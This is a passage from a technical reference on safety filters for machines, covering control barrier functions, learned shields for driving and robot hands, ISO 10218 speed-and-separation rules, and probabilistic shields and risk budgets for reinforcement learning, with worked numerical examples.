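Let $h$ be a smooth function that is non-negative exactly on the safe set. Nagumo's condition restricts the motion only at the boundary, where $h = 0$. The barrier condition, in the form that Ames and colleagues give, applies everywhere:

$$\dot h(x,u) \ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x))$$

Here $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The function $h$ is a control barrier function if every state has an available command that satisfies the condition. At the boundary, the condition is the same as Nagumo's.

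Take a small robot whose commands set its velocity directly, and let $h$ be its distance from a wall in metres. With $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$ per second, the robot may approach at up to 5 metres per second when it is 10 metres away, and at up to 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres away. It cannot hit the wall, because

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{0.5t}\,h\right) = e^{0.5t}\left(\dot h + 0.5h\right) \ge 0$$

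and therefore $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-0.5t}$, which is always positive. A robot that uses the full limit takes 3.2 seconds to get from 10 metres to 2, another 3.2 seconds to get to 40 centimetres, and never arrives.

The condition also helps if an error puts the system slightly outside the safe set, because $h$ is then negative and the condition requires it to rise. Ames and colleagues consider this a practical advantage, since noise and model errors sometimes push a real machine out of the set.

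### The smallest correction

For many machines the command enters the dynamics linearly, $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$. The rate of change of $h$ is then $\nabla h \cdot f + a \cdot u$, where $a = g^\top \nabla h$ measures how strongly each part of the command affects $h$. The filter looks for the command closest to the requested one:

$$\min_u \ \tfrac12\|u - u_{\text{req}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h \cdot f + a \cdot u \ \ge\ -\alpha(h)$$

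This is a **quadratic program**, an optimisation problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints. With a single constraint and no limits on the command, the solution has a simple formula. Let $s = \nabla h \cdot f + a \cdot u_{\text{req}} + \alpha(h)$ be the amount by which the requested command satisfies the constraint. If $s \ge 0$, the command passes unchanged. If $s$ is negative, the permitted commands lie on the far side of a plane perpendicular to $a$, and the shortest way there is straight along $a$:

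$$u = u_{\text{req}} - \frac{s}{\|a\|^2}\,a$$

Suppose the robot is 2 metres from the wall and its controller outputs a velocity of 3 metres per second towards the wall and 2 metres per second along it. The limit is 1 metre per second towards the wall, so $s = -2$. The filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 1 metre per second and leaves the speed along it unchanged.

The formula fails if $a = 0$, which happens when the command doesn't affect $\dot h$ directly, as with a car's brakes and its distance from the wall. One remedy is to use a different $h$. The braking margin $m = d - v^2/(2a_{\max})$ from the earlier example does respond to the brakes at once. With a maximum deceleration $a_{\max}$ of 5 metres per second squared, the condition $\dot m \ge -0.5m$ requires a deceleration of at least $5\,(1 - 0.5m/v)$. At 10 metres per second this gives:

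| Distance to the wall | Margin | Least braking |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | none |
| 20 m | 10 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 15 m | 5 m | 3.75 m/s² |
| 12 m | 2 m | 4.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 m | 5 m/s² |

The filter never commands more braking than the brakes can deliver, because the set $m \ge 0$ is the viability kernel for these brakes. The designer chooses how early braking starts by setting the factor. If it were 5 per second instead of 0.5, the car could coast until its margin was down to 2 metres. As the factor grows, the filter behaves more like an abrupt switch at the boundary.

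### The inner sets can leak

The barrier condition protects only the set $h \ge 0$. It still allows $h$ to fall at a rate of up to $\alpha(c)$ at the edge of an inner set $\{h \ge c\}$. The robot that starts 10 metres from the wall may cross the 5-metre line after 1.4 seconds and the 1-metre line after 4.6, then stay close to the wall indefinitely.

The condition is designed to let $h$ fall. Ames and colleagues point out that earlier conditions, which did not let $h$ fall at all, made every inner set invariant and were stricter than necessary. Under such a condition, the robot could never get closer to the wall than where it started. But declaring $\{h \ge 5\}$ the normal set does not by itself produce a sound grading, because the system may leave that set and nothing makes it return.

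Applying the barrier condition to $h - 5$ would keep the robot at least 5 metres from the wall and push it back if it strayed closer, but the push weakens as the robot returns. At 2 metres from the wall, $\dot h \ge -0.5(h-5)$ requires a retreat of at least 1.5 metres per second. A robot that does no more than the condition requires is still about a centimetre short of the 5-metre line after 11 seconds and never reaches it.

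The filter of Schneeberger and colleagues, by contrast, guarantees a return from the transitional region (the cautionary band) to the nominal region (the normal set) within a finite time. Besides barrier functions for the outer boundary, they construct a function $W$ that is zero on the edge of the nominal region and positive in the transitional region, where the filter must ensure

$$\dot W \le -d(x), \qquad d(x) > 0$$

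Since the transitional region is closed and bounded, $d$ has a smallest value $\ell > 0$ there. $W$ therefore falls by at least $\ell$ every second, and the system is back in the nominal region after at most $W(x_0)/\ell$ seconds, where $x_0$ is the starting state. A rule that required the robot to retreat at a steady 0.2 metres per second would bring it from 2 metres back to 5 metres in 15 seconds.

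The drawback is that the system cannot work in the band. An ordinary barrier function would let the robot stop 2 metres from the wall to pick up a parcel, whereas this filter would drive it away. A guaranteed return therefore suits machines that have no reason to stay in the band, such as a power converter with excess voltage.

Schneeberger and colleagues find the functions using **sum-of-squares optimisation**. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares can't be negative anywhere, and a solver can search for such a sum without checking individual states. The search also yields an explicit controller that meets the barrier and return conditions together within the actuator limits, so the quadratic program always has a solution in the safe set. The search took about six minutes for their converter with three state variables, and about 80 minutes when they added the target current as a fourth.

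### Two boundaries in one constraint

Moon and colleagues want something different from the band. In their cut-in example the car is already outside its normal set, and the filter must still prevent a collision. They start from a safety measure $H$, such as distance, with a primary threshold $H_1$ and a lower failsafe threshold $H_0$, and rescale it:

$$h = \frac{H - H_1}{H_1 - H_0}$$

The system is in its normal set if $h \ge 0$, in danger if $-1 < h < 0$, and in a catastrophe if $h \le -1$. The filter enforces

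$$\dot h \ \ge\ -\beta\!\left(\frac{h}{h+1}\right)$$

where $\beta$, like $\alpha$, is increasing and zero at zero. Near $h = 0$ the fraction is almost equal to $h$, so the constraint behaves like an ordinary barrier. As $h$ approaches $-1$, the denominator goes to zero and the required retreat becomes infinitely fast.

In their test case the wall is at position 1 metre and the primary boundary at 3 metres. With a gain of 3 per second, and for an object whose velocity the controller sets directly, the two rules compare as follows:

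| Position | Ordinary barrier | Two-layer barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | approach at 21 m/s or less | approach at 4.7 m/s or less |
| 2 m | retreat at 3 m/s or more | retreat at 6 m/s or more |
| 1.1 m | retreat at 5.7 m/s or more | retreat at 114 m/s or more |

As a side effect, the two-layer rule caps the approach at 6 metres per second even far from the wall, because the fraction never exceeds 1 (top row). A designer who wanted only the failsafe layer could keep the ordinary rule for $h \ge 0$ and use the fraction for $h < 0$.

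The constraint guarantees that a system in the normal set stays there, for the same reason as with any barrier function. It also guarantees that a system that starts in the danger zone never reaches the failsafe boundary and moves back towards the normal set.

The proof of the second guarantee treats the constraint as a spring that stiffens without limit. The energy stored in such a spring is

$$E(h) = h - \ln(h+1)$$

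which is zero at $h = 0$ and infinite at $h = -1$. Its rate of change is $\dot E = \dot h \cdot h/(h+1)$. In the danger zone the fraction is negative, so multiplying the constraint by it reverses the inequality and gives $\dot E < 0$. The energy starts at a finite value and only falls, so the system can't reach a point where it would be infinite.

Cars and robots usually control acceleration, not velocity. For them, Moon and colleagues add a damper to the spring:

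$$\ddot h + 2\zeta\omega\,\dot h + \omega^2\,\frac{h}{h+1} \ \ge\ 0$$

The number $\omega$ sets the stiffness and $\zeta$ the damping. The energy now includes a kinetic term, $\tfrac12\dot h^2$, which counts only while the object moves towards danger. During an approach, the total energy falls at a rate of at least $2\zeta\omega\,\dot h^2$, so the object must stop before $h = -1$, however fast it was going. The guarantee for the normal set is weaker. It requires $\zeta > 1$ and covers only states in which the approach is slow enough for the remaining distance, so a fast object can still leave the normal set.

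### The wall test

The comparison in the paper is with an **exponential barrier**, the usual extension of barrier functions to systems controlled through acceleration. It applies the barrier condition twice, which for constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ gives

$$\ddot h + (k_1+k_2)\,\dot h + k_1k_2\,h \ \ge\ 0$$

This is also a spring and damper, but with constant stiffness. It guarantees safety only if $h \ge 0$ and $\dot h + k_1h \ge 0$ at the start, so a high initial speed can break this guarantee.

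In the simulations, an object moves towards the wall at 25 metres per second, and its main controller aims for a point behind the wall. The object hit the wall from starting positions of 2 and 5 metres under the exponential barrier, but stopped in time from both under the two-layer barrier, with both strong ($\zeta = 2$) and weak ($\zeta = 0.5$) damping. The start at 5 metres is outside the danger zone and too fast for the normal-set guarantee, so neither theorem covers it as stated. The energy argument still applies, because during an approach it does not depend on the sign of $h$.

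The paper gives the peak acceleration as about $10^{-8}$ metres per second squared in one place, which is too small to prevent a crash, and as values between 200 and 5,500 in another. Recalculating the motion from the control laws confirms only the value of 200. The table lists the recalculated impact speeds and peak accelerations, and the smallest constant deceleration that would avoid a crash, $v^2/(2d)$.

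| | Start at 2 m | Start at 5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the wall | 1 m | 4 m |
| Least deceleration needed | 312 m/s² | 78 m/s² |
| Exponential barrier | hits the wall at 20 m/s | hits the wall at 5 m/s |
| Two-layer, strong damping: peak | about 300,000 m/s² | about 200 m/s² |
| Two-layer, weak damping: peak | about 400 million m/s² | about 250,000 m/s² |

In the most extreme run, the object stops about 40 nanometres from the wall.

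### What limited brakes do to the guarantee

Moon and colleagues state that they leave out actuator limits, and their theorem depends on this omission. With unlimited acceleration, any object short of the wall can still stop, so there are no doomed states. The car in the first example of this reference brakes at 8 metres per second squared and needs 39 metres to stop from 25 metres per second, so both starts are doomed states for it.

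Restating the two-layer constraint in terms of the braking margin $m$ would not fix it. The constraint would require the margin to grow in the danger zone, but while a car moves towards a wall, even full braking only keeps the margin constant. The ordinary barrier on $m$ works with real brakes because, at the boundary, it requires only that the margin not shrink.

The two-layer idea can still be useful where the actuators are strong compared with the speeds involved, or where a breach of the normal set leaves plenty of room, as when a car cuts in ahead at nearly the same speed. The designer would have to check that the filter's commands stay within the actuator limits for every starting state it is meant to cover, which amounts to computing part of the kernel.

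The definition of a barrier function should include actuator limits. In *SafeSpace*, Ong, van Wijk and colleagues (2026) require that in every state of the safe set, some command within those limits satisfies the barrier condition. They note that the sets engineers certify this way are often much smaller than necessary, so they certify several small sets, each with its own backup controller, and combine them in one quadratic program that lets a spacecraft move between them.

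### Smooth filters from a learned value function

A safety value function $V(x)$ solves the problem of actuator limits, because its computation considers only commands that the machine can carry out. The difficulty is computing it for systems with many variables. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, use reinforcement learning to approximate a related function, $Q(x,u)$, the worst future margin if the system takes action $u$ now and the safest actions afterwards. Their filter sends the command closest to the requested one that satisfies

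$$Q(x,u) \ \ge\ \gamma\,V(x), \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

For example, if $V(x)$ is 2 metres and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the shield blocks any command that would reduce the worst future margin below 1.8 metres. With $\gamma = 0$, it allows any command that keeps safety possible.

If the functions are exact, the filter is guaranteed to work. In any safe state, the safest action has $Q(x,u) = V(x)$, which is at least $\gamma V(x)$, so a permitted command always exists. The value at the next state is never below $Q(x,u)$, so a permitted command cannot make it negative. Checking a command requires no model of the dynamics, so the filter can be used with a commercial racing simulator whose equations the researchers could not see.

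A learned $Q$ is an approximation, so the guarantee holds only if $Q$ is accurate enough. The network in this study took 133 inputs, including tyre slip and the distances to the track edges and the nearest opponent. It trained for more than three weeks, partly on deliberately dangerous situations.

The researchers then tested it with 83 people in the simulator Assetto Corsa. Each person drove for five minutes without help, then for ten minutes with the smooth filter, a last-resort filter or no filter, and then for another five without help. Both filters used the same network. The last-resort filter did nothing until $V$ reached zero and then took over completely.

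| | Smooth filter | Last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 29 | 29 |
| Share of time intervening | 30.3% | 19.7% |
| Average change to the driver's input | 0.184 | 0.305 |

The smooth filter intervened more often than the last-resort filter but changed the driver's steering, throttle and brake inputs less. Drivers who used the smooth filter reported more control, a smoother drive and greater satisfaction than those who used the last-resort filter. Their sense of control did not differ significantly from that of the 25 people who drove without help.

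The smooth filter is the less permissive of the two, as the opening section defines permissiveness, because it blocks commands that would still have been safe. The drivers evidently cared more about how strongly the filter intervened, which is a good reason not to judge a shield for human operators by permissiveness alone.

In the study, drivers left the track far less often with the smooth filter than with no filter. The smooth filter also had fewer failures than the last-resort filter, but the difference was not statistically significant. The reduction in collisions was not statistically significant either, even compared with unassisted driving. The opponents did not try to cause crashes during training, because a filter that had to withstand deliberate side-swipes would have made overtaking impossible.

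Adjustable caution also works on physical hardware. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses a robot hand to move objects such as a wineglass and a knife into requested positions. A second network adds corrections to the main controller's commands, and the operator can scale these corrections up or down. With motion capture tracking the objects, the filter cut drops from 16 to 4, while the share of goals reached fell from 95.2 to 91.5 per cent. With only a wrist camera, it cut drops from 88 to 46. The filter has no proof of safety, and the weaker result with the camera suggests that it depends heavily on good sensing.

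### Robots that work beside people

Factories have graded restrictions of this kind too. Under **speed and separation monitoring**, an industrial robot slows down as a person approaches and stops before the person can reach it. The current international standard for robot cells is part 2 of ISO 10218, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, describe how this edition absorbed an older technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, including its formula for the protective distance:

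$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

- $S_h$ is how far the person moves before the robot has stopped;
- $S_r$ is how far the robot moves during its reaction time;
- $S_s$ is its braking distance;
- $C$ allows for a hand or arm that reaches into the zone before the sensor detects it;
- $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives values for a small robot arm moving at 0.3 metres per second. The arm reacts in 0.08 seconds and stops in another 0.15, while a person approaches at 0.8 metres per second. If the arm brakes evenly, the terms add up to $0.184 + 0.024 + 0.023 + 0.08 + 0.02 + 0.02$, or about 35 centimetres. The first term, the person's movement, is more than half of the total. At 1.6 metres per second, the walking speed safety engineers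 normally assume, the distance rises to 53 centimetres.

The formula also works in reverse, as a speed limit for each distance. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, use a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared and a fixed allowance of 25 centimetres. The robot may then approach the person at these speeds:

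| Distance to the person | Highest approach speed |
|---|---|
| 0.49 m or less | 0 |
| 0.70 m | 0.25 m/s |
| 0.94 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 1.48 m | 1 m/s |

Many cells use a simpler rule. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a laser scanner that monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot stops if someone enters the inner field and runs at full speed if both fields are empty. When someone is only in the outer field, the robot's speed increases linearly with their distance. With the inner boundary at 0.49 metres, the outer at 1.48 metres and a full speed of 1 metre per second, this linear rule is safe under the same assumptions. The exact speed limit rises steeply with distance at first and then flattens, so a straight line between two points on its curve stays below it.

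The guarantee for a person differs from the one for the wall because a person can walk up to a stationary robot and touch it, and no command to the robot can prevent this. The unsafe set therefore contains only contact that occurs while the robot is moving.

Robots get much less done when their safety rules assume the worst about people. Parma and colleagues simulated 15,000 seconds of work near a moving person. With the classical speed limit, the robot averaged 15 per cent of its normal speed and completed 41 laps of its task. With a barrier-function filter, it completed 994 laps, but the arm strayed far from its path. A second version of the filter, which could also slow the robot down and had to keep it close to the path, reduced the average path error by 63 per cent. Some of the gain over the classical limit comes from a weaker assumption about the person. The classical rule treats the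 person as always walking towards the robot, whereas the barrier functions use the measured motion and assume that the acceleration stays constant while the robot brakes.

The loss can be smaller. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), each link of the robot has a spherical stop zone that grows with the robot's speed, and production took 11 per cent longer than it did without interventions. The size of the delay probably depends on how often people come near the robot.

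All these rules need a reliable stopping time. The manufacturer can measure it for a robot arm bolted to the floor. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that this is harder for a walking robot because it has to keep its balance while it stops. Its stopping time therefore depends on its balance controller and on where it is in its stride. Engineers can use the longest time they have measured, but they cannot yet certify it. If the balance controller is a neural network, the protective distance depends on a component that nobody has proved safe.

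## What can a shield promise when outcomes are random?

The guarantees described so far cover every disturbance within an assumed bound, however unlikely. When outcomes are random, a shield can provide a weaker guarantee that failure will be rare. This gives the controller more freedom, but a shield that checks one action at a time cannot easily enforce a guarantee over a whole run.

### Why not demand zero risk?

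A shield that rules out failure with certainty has to keep a delivery drone on the ground if very strong gusts are possible, even if they are very improbable. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* that a policy meeting such a strict requirement may not exist.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, measured how much a guarantee of safety restricts a controller in a small simulated corridor with slippery cells and a pit. A controller trained only for reward fell into the pit with probability 12.5 per cent. A shield that guaranteed it would never fall in allowed only 2 per cent of the controller's choices. The controller needed no shield if the user would accept a 20 per cent chance of failure.

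The alternative is to set a limit $\nu$ on the total probability of failure. The limit has to apply to a mission or a period of time, because risk accumulates. If every step carries an unavoidable risk of one in a million and the machine takes ten steps a second, the total reaches 3.5 per cent after an hour and approaches 100 per cent as the machine keeps running.

### Small risks add up

If each step fails independently with probability $p$, the probability of at least one failure in $n$ steps is

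$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With a 1 per cent risk at each of 100 steps, the total risk is 63 per cent. Keeping the total at 1 per cent limits the risk at each step to about 0.01 per cent.

If the failures are not independent, the total risk is harder to calculate, but it never exceeds the sum of the individual risks. *RECREG* (2026) uses this fact, called the union bound, to build a shield. Each step $t$ gets a risk allowance $\epsilon_t$. If the allowances add up to at most $\epsilon$, and a backup policy meets the limit from the starting state, the whole run is safe with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. The allowances can cover an endless run if they shrink fast enough, for instance by half at every step, but the later steps are then allowed almost no risk.

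Looking ahead does not solve the problem. An earlier section defined $\text{risk}(s,a)$ as the probability of failure if the system takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as safely as possible. Suppose a drone can either hover without risk or inspect a wall, which ends in a crash 1 per cent of the time and otherwise returns the drone to where it was. An inspection has a risk of exactly 1 per cent, because the drone could hover forever afterwards. A shield that accepts risks of up to 1 per cent therefore allows an inspection at every step. Each inspection's risk is calculated as if the drone will then hover, but if it keeps inspecting, it has a 63 per cent chance of crashing within 100 inspections.

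### Threshold shields

Jansen and colleagues designed the best-known shield of this kind. The designer chooses a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and the shield allows action $a$ in state $s$ if

$$\delta \cdot \text{risk}(s,a) \ \le\ \min_{a'} \text{risk}(s,a')$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, the shield allows actions at most twice as risky as the safest one available. With $\delta = 1$ it allows only the safest actions, and with $\delta = 0$ it blocks nothing.

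Because the test is relative, at least one action always passes, even in a state where every action is dangerous. The drawback is that when some action has no risk, the right-hand side is zero, so for any $\delta$ above zero the shield blocks every action with any risk, just like a shield that requires certainty. The shield of Rieder and colleagues, described earlier, and the one in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* use an absolute threshold instead.

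Neither test limits the total risk over many choices. Jansen and colleagues say that a sequence of bad choices may still break the safety rule with high probability. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the system may reach states in which the shield's guarantee no longer holds.

Threshold shields can still help a great deal. Jansen and colleagues tested one with a ten-step look-ahead during 300 training games of Pac-Man. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won from 4 to 84 per cent. In a larger maze with three ghosts, it raised the share only from 1 to 7 per cent, and with four ghosts the learner won no games with or without the shield. A ten-step look-ahead was too short to keep several ghosts from surrounding the player.

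### Two shortcuts and a landing

Heck and colleagues give a small counterexample that can be pictured as a drone's route. The drone reaches two passages in turn. At each, it can take a safe detour or a shortcut that ends in a crash 10 per cent of the time. It must then land on a gusty roof, and the landing fails 10 per cent of the time whatever the controller does. The total risk of failure may be at most 20 per cent.

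| First passage | Second passage | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | Detour | 10% |
| Shortcut | Detour | 19% |
| Detour | Shortcut | 19% |
| Shortcut | Shortcut | 27.1% |

At the first passage, the shortcut has a risk of $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$, compared with 0.1 for the detour. The shortcut is below an absolute threshold of 20 per cent and also passes the relative test with $\delta = 0.5$. The figures at the second passage are the same, so the shield allows both shortcuts and the drone exceeds the limit.

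A simple identity explains the result. Write $\text{risk}(s)$ for the risk of the safest action in $s$. For any mission that ends, the total probability of failure under a policy $\pi$ is

$$P_\pi(\text{failure}) = \text{risk}(s_0) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \big(\text{risk}(s_k,a_k) - \text{risk}(s_k)\big)\Big]$$

The total risk is therefore the unavoidable risk at the start plus the average total extra risk that the controller's choices add along the way. For the drone that takes both shortcuts, this gives $10 + 9 + 0.9 \times 9 = 27.1$ per cent. The factor 0.9 appears because the drone reaches the second passage only if it survives the first. A threshold shield limits each term of the sum but not the sum.

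The second shortcut is acceptable only if the drone took a detour instead of the first, but the drone is in the same place either way. A shield that enforces the limit and still lets the drone choose either one of the shortcuts must therefore record whether the drone took the first.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Memory solves the drone's problem but not the general one. Heck and colleagues define the two properties an ideal shield would have:

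- **Strong safety:** whatever the controller, the shielded system fails with probability at most $\nu$.
- **Strong permissiveness:** if a controller already meets the limit without a shield, the shield never changes any of its choices.

For $\nu = 0$, a shield built from the viability kernel has both properties, as an earlier section explained. Heck and colleagues prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, some systems have no shield with both properties.

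In the paper's example, a fair coin sends the system left or right, and on each side the controller can choose a harmless action or one that is certain to fail. The probability of failure may be at most 0.5.

1. One controller chooses the failing action on the left and the harmless one on the right. It fails half the time, which meets the limit, so a fully permissive shield must allow the failing action on the left.
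2. Another controller does the reverse. It also meets the limit, so the shield must allow the failing action on the right.
3. A third controller chooses the failing action on both sides. If the coin sends it left, its history and its proposed action are identical to those of the first controller, so the shield allows the action. If the coin sends it right, they are identical to those of the second, and the shield allows the action again. This controller always fails, so the shield is not safe.

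Memory doesn't help, because the missing information is about a branch the system did not take. The shield would have to analyse the controller to determine what it would have done there, and engineers use shields largely to avoid that analysis.

The result does not depend on the limit being high. For a limit of 1 per cent, the same argument applies to a system that reaches the fork with probability 2 per cent and otherwise finishes safely. One failing action then gives a total failure probability of 1 per cent, and two give 2 per cent.

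### Assuming the best or the worst about the other branches

If the shield cannot observe the other branches, it has to assume something about them. The **optimistic shield** of Heck and colleagues assumes that the controller acts as safely as possible everywhere else. It adds up the extra risk along the actual history and allows an action as long as

$$\sum_k p_k\,\big(\text{risk}(s_k,a_k) - \text{risk}(s_k)\big) \ \le\ \nu - \text{risk}(s_0)$$

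where $p_k$ is the probability of the history up to step $k$. If the controller picks its actions at random, the formula uses the average over its choices. The drone may add 10 percentage points to the unavoidable 10. The first shortcut adds 9, and the second would bring the sum to 17.1, so the shield allows either shortcut but never both. In this case it makes exactly the right decisions. At the fork, each failing action adds 50 points, which is just within the limit, so the shield allows both and the third controller always fails.

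The **pessimistic shield** assumes that the controller does the worst possible thing on every other branch. Let $\text{worst}(s)$ be the highest probability of failure that any controller could cause from $s$, and $\text{worst}(s,a)$ the same after action $a$. The shield allows a risky action only once the controller has ruled out enough of the worst case:

$$\sum_k p_k\,\big(\text{worst}(s_k) - \text{worst}(s_k,a_k)\big) \ \ge\ \text{worst}(s_0) - \nu$$

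The drone's worst-case risk is 27.1 per cent and has to fall by 7.1 points, to 20 per cent. The shield blocks the first shortcut because taking it would leave the worst case unchanged. The detour lowers the worst case to 19 per cent, so the shield then allows the second shortcut. It never allows the first, even though taking only the first shortcut is as risky as taking only the second. At the fork, the shield blocks both failing actions.

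Heck and colleagues prove that the optimistic shield is strongly permissive and the pessimistic shield is strongly safe. The optimistic shield is also safe in a weaker sense, since the choices along any single run are ones that some safe policy could have made. The pessimistic shield is also permissive in a weaker sense, since it intervenes only when the choices so far are compatible with some unsafe policy.

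### Saturated shields

At the fork, a safe shield could allow the failing action on the left and block it on the right, or the reverse. It could also let a controller choose the failing action with probability up to $p$ on the left and up to $1-p$ on the right, which again keeps the total probability of failure at or below 0.5. Heck and colleagues call such shields **saturated**. They are safe, and no other safe shield allows all the same policies plus at least one more. A saturated shield exists for every finite MDP and every limit, but there are usually many, and each allows policies that another blocks, so someone has to choose which policies are most important to allow.

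Heck and colleagues leave that decision to data. Their method starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and extends it using logs of what the controller has tried to do:

1. Take the next logged pair, which consists of a history and the choice the controller proposed after it.
2. Add this pair, and the choices that lead to it, to the list of exceptions the shield allows.
3. Calculate the highest probability of failure that any controller could now cause.
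4. Keep the addition if this probability is at most $\nu$, and otherwise discard it.

Every shield in the sequence is safe, and with more data the sequence approaches a saturated shield. The order of the log matters because an early exception of little use can use up allowed risk, leaving too little for a later one.

The method also works during operation, but the shield may only change between episodes. If it changed during an episode, the method would fail at the fork. On a run to the left, the shield would find no exceptions on the right and would immediately allow the failing action. The same would happen on a run to the right, with the sides reversed, so the third controller would always fail. Waiting until the next episode ensures that the exceptions on both sides come from one common list. The drawback is that the shield blocks each risky choice the first time the controller proposes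 it.

### How the shields compare in experiments

Heck and colleagues tested these shields on four simulated tasks: the slippery corridor, a power-management task and two drone deliveries of different sizes. The tasks had between 15 and about 87,000 states. They combined each task with three controllers and three limits. The table shows the results for the controllers trained only for reward, with a limit of 20 per cent. In each pair of figures, the first is the probability of failure and the second is the share of choices that the shield allowed.

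| | No shield: failure | Certain safety: allowed | Additive threshold | Built from logged histories | Built from logs, current state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 2.0% | 12.5% / 73.5% | 12.5% / 96.8% | 12.5% / 73.5% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 77.1% | 47.9% / 100% | 9.7% / 90.8% | 15.5% / 92.4% |
| Small drone task | 24.0% | 20.7% | 24.0% / 100% | 20.0% / 65.6% | 5.4% / 23.9% |
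| Large drone task | 91.2% | 16.0% | 13.9% / 91.5% | 20.0% / 74.3% | 0% / 16.0% |

The additive threshold limits the difference between an action's risk and that of the safest action. It let the probability of failure exceed the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations of task, controller and limit. The relative threshold of Jansen and colleagues, which limits the ratio instead, blocked every risky choice because each task has a policy with no risk.

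The optimistic and pessimistic shields did little better. The pessimistic one allowed almost the same choices as the shield that requires certainty. The optimistic one hardly restrained a controller that acted at random. In the corridor, this controller failed 73 per cent of the time with or without the shield. This is because a controller that spreads its choices over many paths makes each path improbable, so $p_k$ in the formula shrinks quickly and the sum for any one run stays small.

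The shields built from logged histories stayed within every limit and were usually the most permissive of the safe shields. Heck and colleagues used a million logged steps for each, but about 40,000 steps (800 episodes of 50 steps) were enough in most cases to come close to the final result. The version that learned during operation was only slightly less permissive.

More data does not always help. On the small drone task, with a million steps from the random controller, the shield still allowed 72.2 per cent of the choices, the same share as when safety had to be certain. Such a controller probably almost never repeats a long history, so the exceptions seldom apply again. A shield that ignored the history, built from the same kind of log, allowed 81.2 per cent at the 20 per cent limit.

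The checks are fast enough for many uses. The shields built from logged histories handled 1,600 to 2,300 choices per second, including the simulation, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the simpler shield, which requires certainty. The history-based shields needed up to about 390 megabytes of extra memory, and the simpler shield needed at most about 10. All the shields used the exact probabilities of the simulated world, and a later section covers what happens when those probabilities are unknown.

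### Risk budgets

The fork defeats a shield because the controller never has to say what it would do on the other side. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, change this by adding a **risk budget** $q$ to the state. The budget is the probability of failure that the controller may still cause from that point on, and it starts at $\nu$. With each action, the controller must also declare a budget $q(s')$ for every possible next state. The shield accepts the declaration if

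$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q(s') \ \le\ q \qquad\text{and}\qquad q(s') \ge \text{risk}(s') \ \text{ for every } s'$$

The first condition prevents the controller from allocating more risk than its budget allows. The second ensures that every next state gets enough of the budget to cover its unavoidable risk, so the controller can always continue without exceeding it.

The proof of safety uses the average budget, which starts at $\nu$ and never rises. A state in which failure has occurred has a risk of 1, so its budget must be 1. If the system failed with a probability greater than $\nu$, these budgets alone would push the average above $\nu$. The probability of failure is therefore at most $\nu$.

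The drone starts with a budget of 20 per cent. If it takes the first shortcut, the 10 per cent chance of a crash uses $0.1 \times 1$ of that budget, and the budget $y$ after a successful passage must satisfy $0.1 + 0.9\,y \le 0.2$. This leaves at most 11.1 per cent, which is enough for the landing but not for another shortcut. If the drone takes the detour instead, it keeps the full 20 per cent and can take the second shortcut.

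At the fork, the controller has to divide its budget before the coin lands. It can declare 1 for the left and 0 for the right, or the reverse, or 0.5 for each. The shield therefore allows the first two controllers to make their choices, but the third would have to declare 1 for both sides, which exceeds its budget. This does not contradict the impossibility result, which concerns shields that receive only the history and the proposed choice. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a shield that also receives the declared budgets allows every safe policy and no unsafe ones, even if only ranges for the probabilities are known.

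An engineer cannot put this shield around a finished network that outputs only steering commands, because the controller has to work with the shield. The learner must also handle an extra continuous variable and many more possible actions, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues say may slow its training. In their tests, which included a Pac-Man game with more than 100,000 states and a limit of 1 per cent, the controllers stayed within the limits both during and after training.

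If nobody can calculate the exact risks, the controller can learn to estimate them, but errors in the estimates weaken the guarantee. *ProSh* (2025) sets a budget for the expected cost of unsafe behaviour and discounts later costs by a factor $\gamma_c$ per step. If the learned cost estimates are wrong by up to $\Delta$, the guarantee loosens by $\gamma_c\Delta/(1-\gamma_c)$. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.001 loosens it by about 0.1. This loosening shrinks to zero as the error does.

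Risk also accumulates if the budget is renewed. A drone that starts every trip with a new crash-risk budget of 1 per cent, and always uses all of it, has a 63 per cent chance of crashing within 100 independent trips.

### Grading the state and the budget together

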